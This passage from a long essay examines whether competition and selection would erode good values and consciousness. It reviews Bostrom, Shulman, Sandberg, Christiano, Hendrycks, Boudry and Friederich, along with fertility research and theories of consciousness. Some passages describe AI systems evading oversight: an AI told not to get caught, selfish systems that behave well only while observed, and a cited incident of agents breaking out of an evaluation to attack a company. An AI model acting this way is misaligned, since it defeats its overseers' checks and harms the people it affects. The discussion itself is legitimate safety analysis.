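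The case looks worse if the rivals start close together, as two factions in our own solar system would. With launch sites as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, the slower faction would lose every distant target if it lagged by more than about eight minutes, and Shulman's trillionth would put it four days behind. It could make that up by launching four days earlier. Shulman also expects random differences, such as meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars, to outweigh such a small lag. If these routinely shifted arrival times by years, four days would hardly change either side's chances. But random differences tend to average out over many journeys, while a speed penalty keeps adding up, so this argument too works only if the race is short enough.

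Launching late has the same effect as travelling more slowly. If the Eudaimonians in the example spent ten more years than the Locusts deciding what kind of future they wanted, they would lose the distant targets just as surely as if their probes were a billionth slower. Deliberating before launch could therefore handicap them much more than the weight of their instructions. Under Shulman's proposal, they could avoid this delay by immediately launching probes with an order to obey later instructions from home, then deciding what to build while the probes were travelling.

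This would let them keep up, but they might have little left when they arrived. If both sides had to burn 90% of everything they reached, an even split would leave the Eudaimonians with only 5% of the original resources. Shulman expects them to burn some resources. Early in the race, burning a galaxy for speed might let them reach many more, which would give them more worthwhile lives in total. Later there would be fewer galaxies left to win. Suppose burning one then gave only a 1% chance of capturing another as good. The Locusts would burn it anyway, while the Eudaimonians would keep it and give up, on average, a hundredth of a galaxy. The Eudaimonians would lose some territory by burning less, but much less than they saved.

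### Hanson's answer and the people who stay behind

Hanson largely accepted Shulman's argument. He thought a group that controlled much of the initial frontier could end up controlling much of whatever resources remained, provided it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and began to enjoy its resources only once it was too far behind to affect the race. He warned that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

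Hanson also pointed to a passage in his chapter about colonists who stay put. Most oases eventually lie far behind the frontier, where their resources can do little to help anyone still racing. A lineage could leave a few settlers at some of these oases and lose hardly any speed. If the settlers could defend themselves, they would fill the region and hold it indefinitely. He thinks selection works only weakly against leaving such settlers, so the character of these regions would depend on fairly arbitrary choices the racers made long before.

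This is a large concession to the Eudaimonians, because competition would dictate how people lived only in a thin shell at the edge, while most of the settled universe would belong to those who had left someone behind. The timing still matters. Suppose colonies at the frontier hold back a millionth of their resources each generation, and so launch a millionth fewer seeds. If they cross a billion light years in hops of ten light years, they make a hundred million hops, and their numbers shrink by a factor of about 10<sup>43</sup> compared with rivals that hold nothing back. If each hop covers a million light years, they make only a thousand hops and lose about 0.1%. Holding back even a little at the frontier can therefore be fatal or nearly harmless, depending on how far a seed can fly. Holding back resources only after falling behind does little harm in either case.

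One of Shulman's readers objected that a probe whose goals mutated might stop caring about happiness, spread slightly faster and take over the frontier. Shulman had already argued that digital copying with error correction makes such mutations very rare. But accurate copying doesn't stop a mind from changing as it learns, so the risk is greater if the probes are societies that think for themselves than if they are simple machines that follow a fixed plan.

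The same reader doubted that settlers could hold what they captured, since they might have to put all their resources into weapons to survive. In Hanson's chapter, an invader has to haul its forces across interstellar space, while the defenders can draw on an entire oasis, so conquest uses more resources than it gains. He allows that long-distance weapons might make it practical to destroy an oasis, but not to capture its resources. Sandberg gives another reason to expect settlements to be safe. Settlers who can convert matter into energy could threaten to waste their own resources rather than surrender them, so an attacker would use up a lot and gain nothing.

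That threat works against rivals who want to use the resources, but it would not deter an attacker who wanted to destroy the settlement. Sandberg recognises this by making an exception for invaders with other goals. The threat also requires the Eudaimonians to be willing to destroy what they were trying to protect. If they would rather surrender than see a galaxy wasted, their enemies may guess this and not be deterred.

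Shulman thought that settlers under threat could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them. But this might waste most of what the resources could provide. Computation needs less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is still cooling, so someone who waits for the far future can do much more with the same matter. Sandberg cites an estimate that spending resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. Eudaimonians who were patient during the race and won half the galaxies, but dared not wait afterwards, would then get only a tiny part of what those galaxies could have given them.

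### How much would a race burn?

Sandberg examined how much of the universe people would need to use up to settle it as fast as possible. In Hanson's model, colonies make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Sandberg considered probes that travel much farther between stops, which makes settlement less wasteful.

Converting more mass into launch energy brings sharply diminishing gains in speed. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*<sup>2</sup>) times the speed of light. Converting 40% of the mass into energy gives 80% of the speed of light, converting 90% gives 99.5%, and converting 99% gives 99.995%.

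Even the last of these increases would matter over billions of light years. Going from 99.5% to 99.995% of light speed saves about 50 million years on a journey of ten billion light years. Rivals would therefore keep trying to go faster, but Sandberg thinks dust and gas would eventually limit their speed. At very high speeds a grain of dust can blow a probe apart, and even thin gas becomes a beam of radiation that heats and damages it. Once both sides reach this limit, extra fuel no longer lets them go faster.

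Reaching the limit takes few resources on a cosmic scale. Sandberg estimates that the mass of one solar system could power millions of kilograms of probes for each of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach. His report therefore does not support the view that large-scale settlement must waste a significant part of the universe. If he is right, the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and still have nearly all the resources left when they stopped.

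Sandberg makes an exception for the case that matters most here, a race between rivals who have both reached the speed limit. Either side can then improve its chances by sending more probes, since some will be lost on the way. He compares these probes to lottery tickets, and they can use up any amount of resources.

A simple contest shows how bad this could be. Suppose two groups compete for a galaxy, each group's chance of winning equals its share of all the probes sent, and each cares only about how many resources it ends up with. If the galaxy is worth *V* and the groups spend *a* and *b*, the first group's expected gain is *Va*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. This is greatest when *Vb*/(*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> = 1. If the groups are alike, each spends *V*/4, so between them they burn half the value of the galaxy. With ten groups the same reasoning gives a loss of 90%. If a thousand probes were enough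 to burn the first half, two groups that agreed to send one probe each would have had the same chances and kept almost everything. (The formula is only one possibility, and the waste would be smaller if additional probes soon stopped helping.)

Two groups that both want to use the galaxy have good reason to make that agreement. The Locusts may not, since by definition they get nothing out of a galaxy except further expansion. The waste is therefore easiest to prevent among rivals least like the Locusts. Sandberg adds that settlers cannot coordinate once they have lost contact, so bad ground rules, or none, could still lead to enormous losses.

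Sandberg is less encouraging about how the winners would divide the universe. If two groups start from the same place with equal technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every target its rival chooses. It then gets everything rather than a proportional share, at least until both sides reach the speed limit. Whether Eudaimonians win would therefore depend on whether they began with 51% of the resources or 49%. Values matter to this result only if they affect who is richer at the start.

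The group with the fastest start also doesn't always win. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends probes directly to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The other group would need 361 years to go directly, but if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can travel the rest of the way fast enough to arrive after 214 years. Sandberg points out that the richer group could have done the same. But a Locust that expands as fast as it can at every moment would lose to a competitor that plans further ahead, so it would need some of the Eudaimonians' patience to be a dangerous competitor.

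### Stealing a rival's strategy

Shulman's reply relies on the general idea that an agent can copy whatever makes its rivals successful and still use what it gains for its own ends. Paul Christiano examined a similar idea about artificial intelligence in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined that AIs with goals hostile to ours control 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divided into 99 groups, each as effective as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, so humans should keep 99% of the influence over the future.

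This requires that for anything the AIs could do to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. Christiano means *flexible* influence, which its owners can decide how to use later. Money is a good example, because a bank account grows the same way whether its owner plans to buy factories or concert halls.

In assuming that eudaemonic agents are at a disadvantage, Bostrom in effect assumes that they can't copy fitness-maximisers in this way. Christiano lists eleven ways copying could fail, several of which apply to agents with human goals even without artificial intelligence.

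People may want to enjoy some things now. Christiano considers a case where humans spend only a tenth of their resources on the long-term future while the AIs spend everything on it, which would raise the AIs' share of influence from 1% to about 9%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggests that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. He would set aside people's short-term preferences and ask how well the rest compete.

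Someone who can divide their wealth once can reasonably enjoy part of it and leave the rest to grow. That option isn't available to people whose good life continually uses resources that would otherwise go toward growth. If music makes one type multiply 10% less than the other each generation, its share falls from half the population to below 1% in 44 generations. If these people postponed the music, they would give up the life they were trying to protect.

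Shulman's Eudaimonians can avoid losing to pure growth-seekers because they want good lives to exist eventually and don't much mind whose lives they are. A probe can carry their plans for ten billion years without depriving anyone on board of pleasures such as music. Their race also ends when there are no more galaxies to reach, while uploads on Earth must keep competing for hardware unless someone makes their property secure. Shulman's reply is therefore a much stronger argument that good values could survive a race into space than that the hobbyists in Bostrom's crowded economy could survive.

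Other goals can rule out certain means, so an agent who refuses to lie, steal or enslave may lose to one who will do all three. Christiano thinks that such strong preferences probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Patience can't remove this handicap. The Eudaimonians could put off their own happiness during the race, but if the fastest probes depended on the labour of suffering minds, copying the Locusts would cause some of the harm the Eudaimonians wanted to prevent.

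Threats are also difficult to copy. Christiano describes a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. If the minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, the majority cannot gain by making the same threat, because it has far more to lose. People who don't care whether the world survives can take risks that others can't. Christiano doubts that accidental destruction is a major problem, since killing everyone on purpose seems much easier than doing so by mistake. He has no firm view on how serious the threats would be.

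Agents who care about living people have another weakness, because they have to keep those people alive and an enemy could release a plague. People in contact with the rest of the world can also be manipulated into wanting something else, and a simple ideology may be easier to spread than the complicated mixture of things that make life good. Isolation would reduce both dangers but would also remove much of what people want from life.

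Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to start from. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who needs only some fitness-maximisers with an advantage that others can't copy. But to show that an agent interested in music or friendship would lose, he would have to show that it needs them during the competition, needs protection its rivals don't need, or refuses to do something that helps its rivals win.

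Christiano also points out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. Eudaimonians who made up 99% of a civilisation could forbid anyone to launch a Locust probe, so they wouldn't have to match its speed or ruthlessness. On Hanson's account of the frontier, though, they would have to act while they could still catch anyone who broke the rule.

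## Whether natural selection acts on people and designed minds, and how fast

The strength and speed of selection determine how long a majority has to restrain fitness-maximisers. Most people alive today spend time on things that don't help them reproduce, and few seem to be outcompeted as a result. If selection on people is weak now, Bostrom needs a reason to expect it to become stronger.

### How farming spread

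Assadi treats the spread of farming as a case in which competition led people to a way of life they would probably not have chosen. Farmers get more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers do, so farming societies could grow larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. The hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone in the world lived by farming.

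Yet early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. People with Stone Age technology could not have arranged a worldwide agreement to keep foraging.

Farmers could win despite their poor health because they far outnumbered foragers. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers well or 1,000 farmers badly. Even if hunger makes each farmer half as strong in a fight as a forager, the farmers together are five times as strong. Foragers who understood this in advance would still have had to take up farming or lose the valley.

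Assadi offers this account only as a plausible reading of the evidence, and some bands may have planted crops because they liked the results. The case is also much milder than what Bostrom fears. Farmers ate worse than their ancestors, but they went on singing, joking and making friends, so competition lowered the quality of life without removing the things he thinks make it worth having. Still, the case supports the idea that people across most of the planet can lose something they would rather have kept, without anyone intending it.

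### Why uncompetitive habits survive

Modern societies keep many practices that competition should have removed. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. The restrictions have lasted even though they lead to medical costs and lost working hours. Some constitutions and many features of the world religions have also endured without giving anyone an obvious advantage. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does.

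He doubts that this will last, partly because the wealth that lets people afford inefficient habits cannot keep growing forever. His other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to keep up. An institution that suits one level of technology may lose its advantage before it has time to spread.

Suppose a certain kind of law makes economies grow 1% a year faster than others, and the countries that have it start with 1% of world output. They would need about 460 years to reach half. If new technology cancelled the advantage after 50 years, they would have reached only 1.6%. If technology stopped changing, the advantage would last long enough for them to reach half.

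This is a good reason not to infer much from the last two centuries. It is less convincing as a forecast, because apparently wasteful practices also survived when technology changed slowly and most people were poor. European monasteries supported celibate monks and nuns for more than a thousand years by recruiting other people's children. Perhaps the monasteries helped their neighbours in ways that made the whole society stronger. But if so, it is hard to know which of our own apparently wasteful practices will turn out to be useful.

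Assadi argues that the important quantity is the number of generations between changes in conditions. A technology that lasts 50 years gives human families about two generations to adapt to it. Uploads that copied themselves daily would have 30 generations to adapt to a technology that lasted a month. Rapid progress may therefore protect people, but not uploads, from selection.

### Selection on people alive today

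Demographers can measure selection on living people fairly directly, by counting children. Large families spread by inheritance only if people who grow up in them have larger families themselves, and in the past they hardly did. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study of 10,931 pairs of English mothers and daughters from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. The correlation between a mother's number of children and her daughter's was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A study of 257 pairs in a French village found a correlation of 0.015. Among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, the correlation between the number of children they had and the size of the family they came from was 0.09 for wives and 0.07 for husbands.

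A short calculation shows what such figures imply. Suppose women average two children each, with a variance of two. The average *child* then comes from a family of three, because large families contribute more children than small ones:

2 + 2/2 = 3.

If daughters inherit a fraction *b* of their family's difference from the average, the next generation will average 2 + *b* children, which is 2.02 if *b* is 0.02 and 2.2 if *b* is 0.2. If each gain lasted and family sizes stayed about as varied, a country where women average 1.5 children would return to 2.1 in about 30 generations at the lower value of *b* and in about three at the higher.

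Birth control could raise or lower *b*. Some early researchers expected it to weaken the resemblance between parents and children, but it also lets couples act on inherited preferences about family size that made no difference before. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Felix Tropf and colleagues compared the genomes of 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands and estimated that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in how many children the women had, with a standard error of five percentage points. In the example above, that would add about a tenth of a child to the average each generation.

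In its population forecasts, the United Nations assumes that fertility in countries which already have small families will settle near a long-run average. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) replaced that assumption with a model in which people partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their model, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so fertility recovers instead of settling. Bostrom expects the same mechanism to operate in a society whose technology and culture stood still. But culture has kept changing, and so far the fall in the number of children people want has outweighed any rebound.

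Hanson warned in *Future Fertility*, on Overcoming Bias, that people cannot predict humanity's future fertility by looking inside themselves. He had seen several young women who were sure they didn't want children change their minds about ten years later. His warning is fair, and it applies equally to assuming that small families are permanent and to being confident that fertility will rebound.

In *Genetic Evidence for Natural Selection in Humans in the Contemporary United States* (2016), Jonathan Beauchamp looked for selection on other traits among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He gave each person a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or years of schooling. People with higher scores for schooling had fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month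 and a half per generation, which is tiny compared with the increase in schooling over the same period.

In *Selection Against Variants in the Genome Associated with Educational Attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in Iceland. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score for educational attainment fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The true decline could be two or three times as fast because the score captures only some of the relevant genes.

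Selection does act on living people, but culture changes much faster. Selection also isn't favouring the tireless workers of Bostrom's second scenario, since genetic variants associated with longer schooling are becoming rarer. In rich countries, higher earnings no longer lead to more children. But if uploads spent their wages on copying themselves, those that earned more would reproduce more.

### What happened to the Hutterites

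The Hutterites, Bostrom's example of fast cultural selection, have changed a great deal since the 1953 study he relied on. His figure of nine children per woman was reasonable for its time. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each, and demographers came to use them as the standard case of a population that doesn't limit births.

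Sato and colleagues (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, used a church book to trace women born between 1901 and 1965 in one of the main Hutterite branches. The number of children per woman fell drastically, beginning with women born in 1931–35. The drop came mostly from married women having fewer children after the age of 30, and later marriage couldn't explain it. Couples would show this pattern if they stopped once they had as many children as they wanted, but Sato and colleagues left the cause open.

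Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that Hutterite women were having 4.8 children each by 1990 and that more people were leaving the colonies. Steven Nolt, who directs the research centre behind the census, suggests that housing may have played a part, because a Hutterite family can't simply add a room as an Amish family can. The census counted 58,392 Hutterites in North America from a 2024 directory, compared with an estimated 47,000 to 55,000 in 2009. At that pace their population would double in roughly 50 to 200 years, whereas the Amish population has been doubling about every 20 years.

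A group that opposed birth control and kept 98% of its children in the community into the 1970s halved its fertility within about two generations. Strict religious groups can't be relied on to keep growing at their measured rates.

The Amish have changed less than the Hutterites. *Amish fertility in the United States* estimates how many children a woman would have if she stayed married throughout her fertile years. Its estimates for the Amish range from 7.1 in population registries to 11.2 among speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch who live on farms without telephones, compared with 4.1 for Americans in general. The decline of Hutterite fertility doesn't refute Bostrom's point, because selection among groups requires only one group that keeps its habits. But it does make it harder to predict which group will eventually make up most of the population, or whether its habits will last long enough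 for that to happen.

These differences can be unsteady. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* reports that practising Catholic women in Britain born in the 1930s had 3.5 children on average, those born in the 1950s had about two, and the youngest group had 2.5. The gap between Catholics and other women narrowed overall but did not disappear.

With modern medicine, an average of four children per woman would be enough to double the population every generation, so a return to the Malthusian condition does not require families of nine. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, Neolithic women averaged four to six children, but at least half of all children died before they could reproduce.

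### The case that selection will favour selfish machines

Evidence about humans is only a limited guide to minds that people copy and redesign. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will act on artificial intelligences, and that the most influential ones will probably be selfish as a result. He believes that competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken efforts to build safe systems, so which AIs spread will depend less and less on what anyone intended.

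He thinks AIs easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Customers with different needs will want different AIs, so AIs will vary. Developers reuse code, data and training methods or imitate their rivals, so new systems will resemble old ones. Some designs will spread further than others.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. This helps the lions' genes spread because the mother will then mate again sooner, but the lions don't need to understand that. By this definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly.

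Hendrycks describes how such behaviour might spread. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Human overseers check the work carefully at first. After a year without a serious error, the checks look like a waste of money, and companies that drop them can undercut those that don't. Eventually AIs take over the design of their successors, and human intentions matter less with each generation.

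He argues that all this could happen quickly, because programs might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. But the speed of selection also depends on how long it takes to tell good versions from bad ones. If customers need a month to notice that one version works better than another, they can complete only 12 rounds of selection a year, however fast the code changes. The higher figures would require a setting in which programs succeed or fail within minutes.

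One of Hendrycks's own examples, the evolution of web browsers, suggests a gentler outcome. He describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users and reached its final version in 2022. Microsoft built the replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome, so a successful design spread by imitation. But users did the selecting, and they chose what they wanted, leaving Internet Explorer because it was slow, unstable and insecure.

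### Dogs, crops and aircraft

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich generalize this point in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of *Darwinian spaces*, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately things copy themselves, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is.

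Textbook cases of natural selection combine accurate copying, many small variations and a fitness landscape smooth enough for a population to improve step by step. Other cases are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves without varying, and empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

Boudry and Friederich give several reasons why AIs are far from textbook cases of natural selection. Companies borrow from one another, so a new feature can spread between unrelated systems, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers can throw out a design and start again, while natural selection mostly works through small changes. Above all, people who can partly foresee the results decide which systems to develop and release.

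Dog breeding shows how much it matters whether humans control selection. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates, as wolves do. But breeders have favoured docile dogs and have killed or refused to breed from many that attacked people. This has produced traits close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows only that AIs will undergo selection in the broad sense that includes dog breeding, but then predicts the results of blind selection in the wild.

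A population is *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it escapes that control. By this definition, today's AIs are domesticated, since people built GPT-5 rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild. But a domesticated system may still be dangerous, because people can select for dangerous traits. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might want the most lethal machines it can get.

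Competition between companies doesn't have to erode safety either. Flying has become safer over decades of competition between airlines, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because governments regulate it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the costs contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that nuclear power, the industry Assadi uses to illustrate an uncompetitive practice, has also become safer, and that some analysts think its regulations have become excessive. Governments can evidently impose large costs for the sake of safety for decades.

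They admit that AI will be harder to control than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. Plant breeders faced a similar difficulty before anyone knew about DNA. The breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but they could still choose which plants to grow.

Unlike a potato, an AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about its origin, but selfishness might first appear by accident, as poison did in the potatoes. If developers can judge only behaviour, their tests would then favour the selfish systems that behave best under observation. Hendrycks similarly says that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Boudry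 and Friederich's best answer is that developers would have to miss the problem for many consecutive generations.

### Machines that evolve

The dispute continued in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they point out that AIs could pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. They want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

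In Tierra, one of the small digital ecosystems that biologists and programmers have created, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appear, and then parasites that live off the parasites. Nobody designed these programs to exploit one another, so Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in software. However, it runs in an isolated environment, and its programs are far simpler than a modern AI.

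The newer systems that worry Müller and colleagues are closer to practical use. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the programming problems used as tests.

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a published model, and a system that its makers selected for docility may later spread because it holds people's attention or gets past filters. Boudry answers that dog breeds also came from thousands of people with different aims, which is one reason they are so varied. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, he says, the harm comes from human motives, as it did when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. The comparison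 supports his claim about where the danger comes from, but it is not very comforting, because cigarettes killed enormous numbers of people even though humans controlled every step of their production.

Boudry also thinks that some AIs will probably become feral at some point. Müller and colleagues warn that efforts to destroy them would favour the ones hardest to destroy, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes an important exception, which is that humans drove several large animals, including mammoths, to extinction. He replies that tame AIs of comparable ability would oppose feral ones, whereas mammoths had no such defenders against humans.

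Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's systems have no drives of their own, because their survival doesn't depend on how well they deceive anyone. One reader responded by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader saw this as a form of self-preservation and replication that needed no malice. The agents remained domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, because OpenAI still decided which models to train and release. But the incident shows that people can lose control of what a system does even while they control how it reproduces.

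### Tame minds in a competitive economy

None of this weakens Bostrom's argument much, because his scenarios don't depend on machines being selfish. In the first scenario, uploads have good reasons to buy each module, and each is docile and useful. Because foresighted buyers choose every module, the whole market counts as domesticated, yet it may still end with nobody conscious. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have collective results that nobody intended, but they ask only whether those results would include selfish and power-hungry AIs.

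The spread of farming shows that domestication and undirected competition can occur together. Farmers decided which wheat to sow and which cattle to breed, but this gave them no control over the competition between farmers and foragers, which determined how nearly everyone would live.

In Bostrom's scenario, the breeders also compete for their own survival. People who prefer a gentle spaniel to a more useful dog lose very little, but an upload that insists on doing its own thinking may lose its hardware to one that rents a cheaper module. Airlines became safer because passengers kept wanting to survive their flights. If the customers who cared about safety had multiplied more slowly than those who bought the cheapest ticket, the pressure on airlines would have changed too.

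Two of Boudry and Friederich's points bear on Bostrom's argument. The first is that traits can spread sideways, from one mind to another. If a music-loving upload can copy a rival's better accounting method, it need not lose because of that method. The time it spends on music would still be a handicap, but that handicap may be much smaller than the original gap in efficiency. Copying would therefore slow the upload's decline, though it would not stop it under the harsh conditions Bostrom assumes.

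Boudry and Friederich also argue that intelligence has been bringing evolution under control. People now choose how many children to have, redesign crops and rewrite their laws. They ask why superintelligent beings would submit to a process as clumsy as blind selection. But every participant can be intelligent while no one controls the overall outcome. Unless everyone can agree to resist a change, foresight may only make it happen sooner, as with the upload that deletes its love of music in advance. Such an agreement is the kind of control that Bostrom says is necessary. Hendrycks also says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent natural selection from taking over.

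*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar concern to existing institutions. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, each replacement may save money while removing one of the reasons to consider what people want, even if no AI seeks power. The effects could reinforce one another, since a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to protect voters from those companies.

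This resembles Bostrom's outsourcers more than Hendrycks's selfish machines do, and it doesn't depend on uploading. It also takes much less time than natural selection, because a company can replace its staff without waiting for a more efficient rival to drive it out of business. But people could lose influence without ceasing to exist or to enjoy life, and those whose property stayed secure might still live well.

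## Whether selection would remove consciousness and enjoyment

Bostrom's first scenario ends with an economy that does everything conscious people could do but contains nobody who feels anything. This can happen only if none of the work requires consciousness. If some of it does, competition will preserve consciousness because it is useful.

The kind of consciousness at issue is *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of a mental state, such as what coffee tastes like to the person drinking it. Philosophers distinguish it from *access consciousness*, in which a system can use information to reason, report and guide its actions. Modules that trade with one another have to share a lot of information, so the outsourcers might well have access consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that AI systems may already have some access consciousness, and treats whether any "raw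 feel" goes with it as a separate question.

### What consciousness might depend on

On one view, any sufficiently capable organisation brings consciousness with it. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica defend a version of this view in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024). They begin with a living body that natural selection has shaped to seek some states and avoid others. On their account, feelings link what happens to such a body with what it is motivated to do next. They argue that to communicate as humans do, a creature must also model itself, other creatures, and itself as others see it, and that it can't do all this without phenomenal consciousness. They conclude that a *philosophical zombie*, which would behave exactly like a person but feel nothing, is impossible.

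If Bennett and colleagues are right, an arithmetic module may feel nothing, because it has no need to model anybody. But an executive-module that bargains on an upload's behalf has to work out what its trading partners think of it, and one that couldn't would lose money. Competition would therefore keep at least the bargaining modules conscious. These conscious inhabitants might be very strange, and the argument doesn't guarantee that they would enjoy themselves. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to software, because Bennett and colleagues reject the idea that a mind is a program separate from the body that runs it.

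Consciousness may instead depend on the particular way human brains are organised, which a better design could drop. The philosopher Susan Schneider takes this possibility seriously. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she calls it a misunderstanding to assume that sophisticated AI will inevitably be conscious, and Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) presents her suggestion that advanced aliens may lack consciousness too. This view makes the Mindless Outsourcers most plausible. A faithful upload would be conscious because it copies the human organisation, but each modification that made it more efficient could take it further from that organisation.

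Blindsight offers some evidence that capable behaviour can occur without feeling. People with damage to the visual cortex may deny seeing anything in part of their visual field and still respond to objects there. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes Nicholas Humphrey's work with Helen, a macaque who could still use her eyes to guide her behaviour rather well after surgeons had removed her visual cortex. But Helen and the human patients were conscious in other ways, so their cases show only that one ability can survive without awareness, not that a whole mind can. Humphrey thinks phenomenal consciousness is useful because it makes our experiences matter to us and so harder to ignore.

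Other researchers tie consciousness to biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he contrasts intelligence with consciousness, which he says is mostly about being. He allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

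If only living things can be conscious, even the most faithful upload would not be. Consciousness would be lost when uploads displaced biological people, before any upload outsourced its mental functions to modules, so the outsourcing Bostrom describes would hardly matter. Hanson's ems would have no experiences to make their lives worth living. Bostrom's remedy of subsidizing music-loving uploads would also fail, because they couldn't enjoy the music. A government that wanted to protect consciousness would have to protect living bodies.

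### What consciousness is for

In November 2025 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* published a theme issue in which 28 scholars considered why consciousness evolved. In their introduction, Fitch and colleagues point out that if feeling has any unique function, zombies are impossible, because an organism without feeling could not perform that function and would behave differently. By the same reasoning, competition would not remove consciousness as long as the economy needed that function performed.

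The argument depends on the word "unique". Fitch and colleagues use feathers to explain what biologists mean by a function. Flight feathers have an asymmetrical shape that helps birds fly, and nobody doubts that this is their function. Yet bats and aeroplanes fly without feathers. Consciousness might likewise be a real adaptation in animals but unnecessary for machines built to do the same work.

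Researchers have proposed several functions for consciousness. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect it with a very open-ended form of learning. Others think it helps an animal choose between competing needs. An animal that is thirsty, hungry and in danger from a predator has to decide what to do first, and how pleasant or unpleasant each feeling is may let it compare these needs on a single scale. But a program could also choose escape over water by giving escape a value of 5 and water a value of 3, and it isn't obvious why comparing those numbers should feel like anything.

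Pain is perhaps the best case for a function that requires feeling. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, admit that people can react to danger without feeling pain. Someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull their hand away before they are aware of the intense pain. But the pain stops them from touching the stove again and makes them protect the hand while it heals. It also warns of many kinds of damage, including new ones, and lets an animal learn from a single experience.

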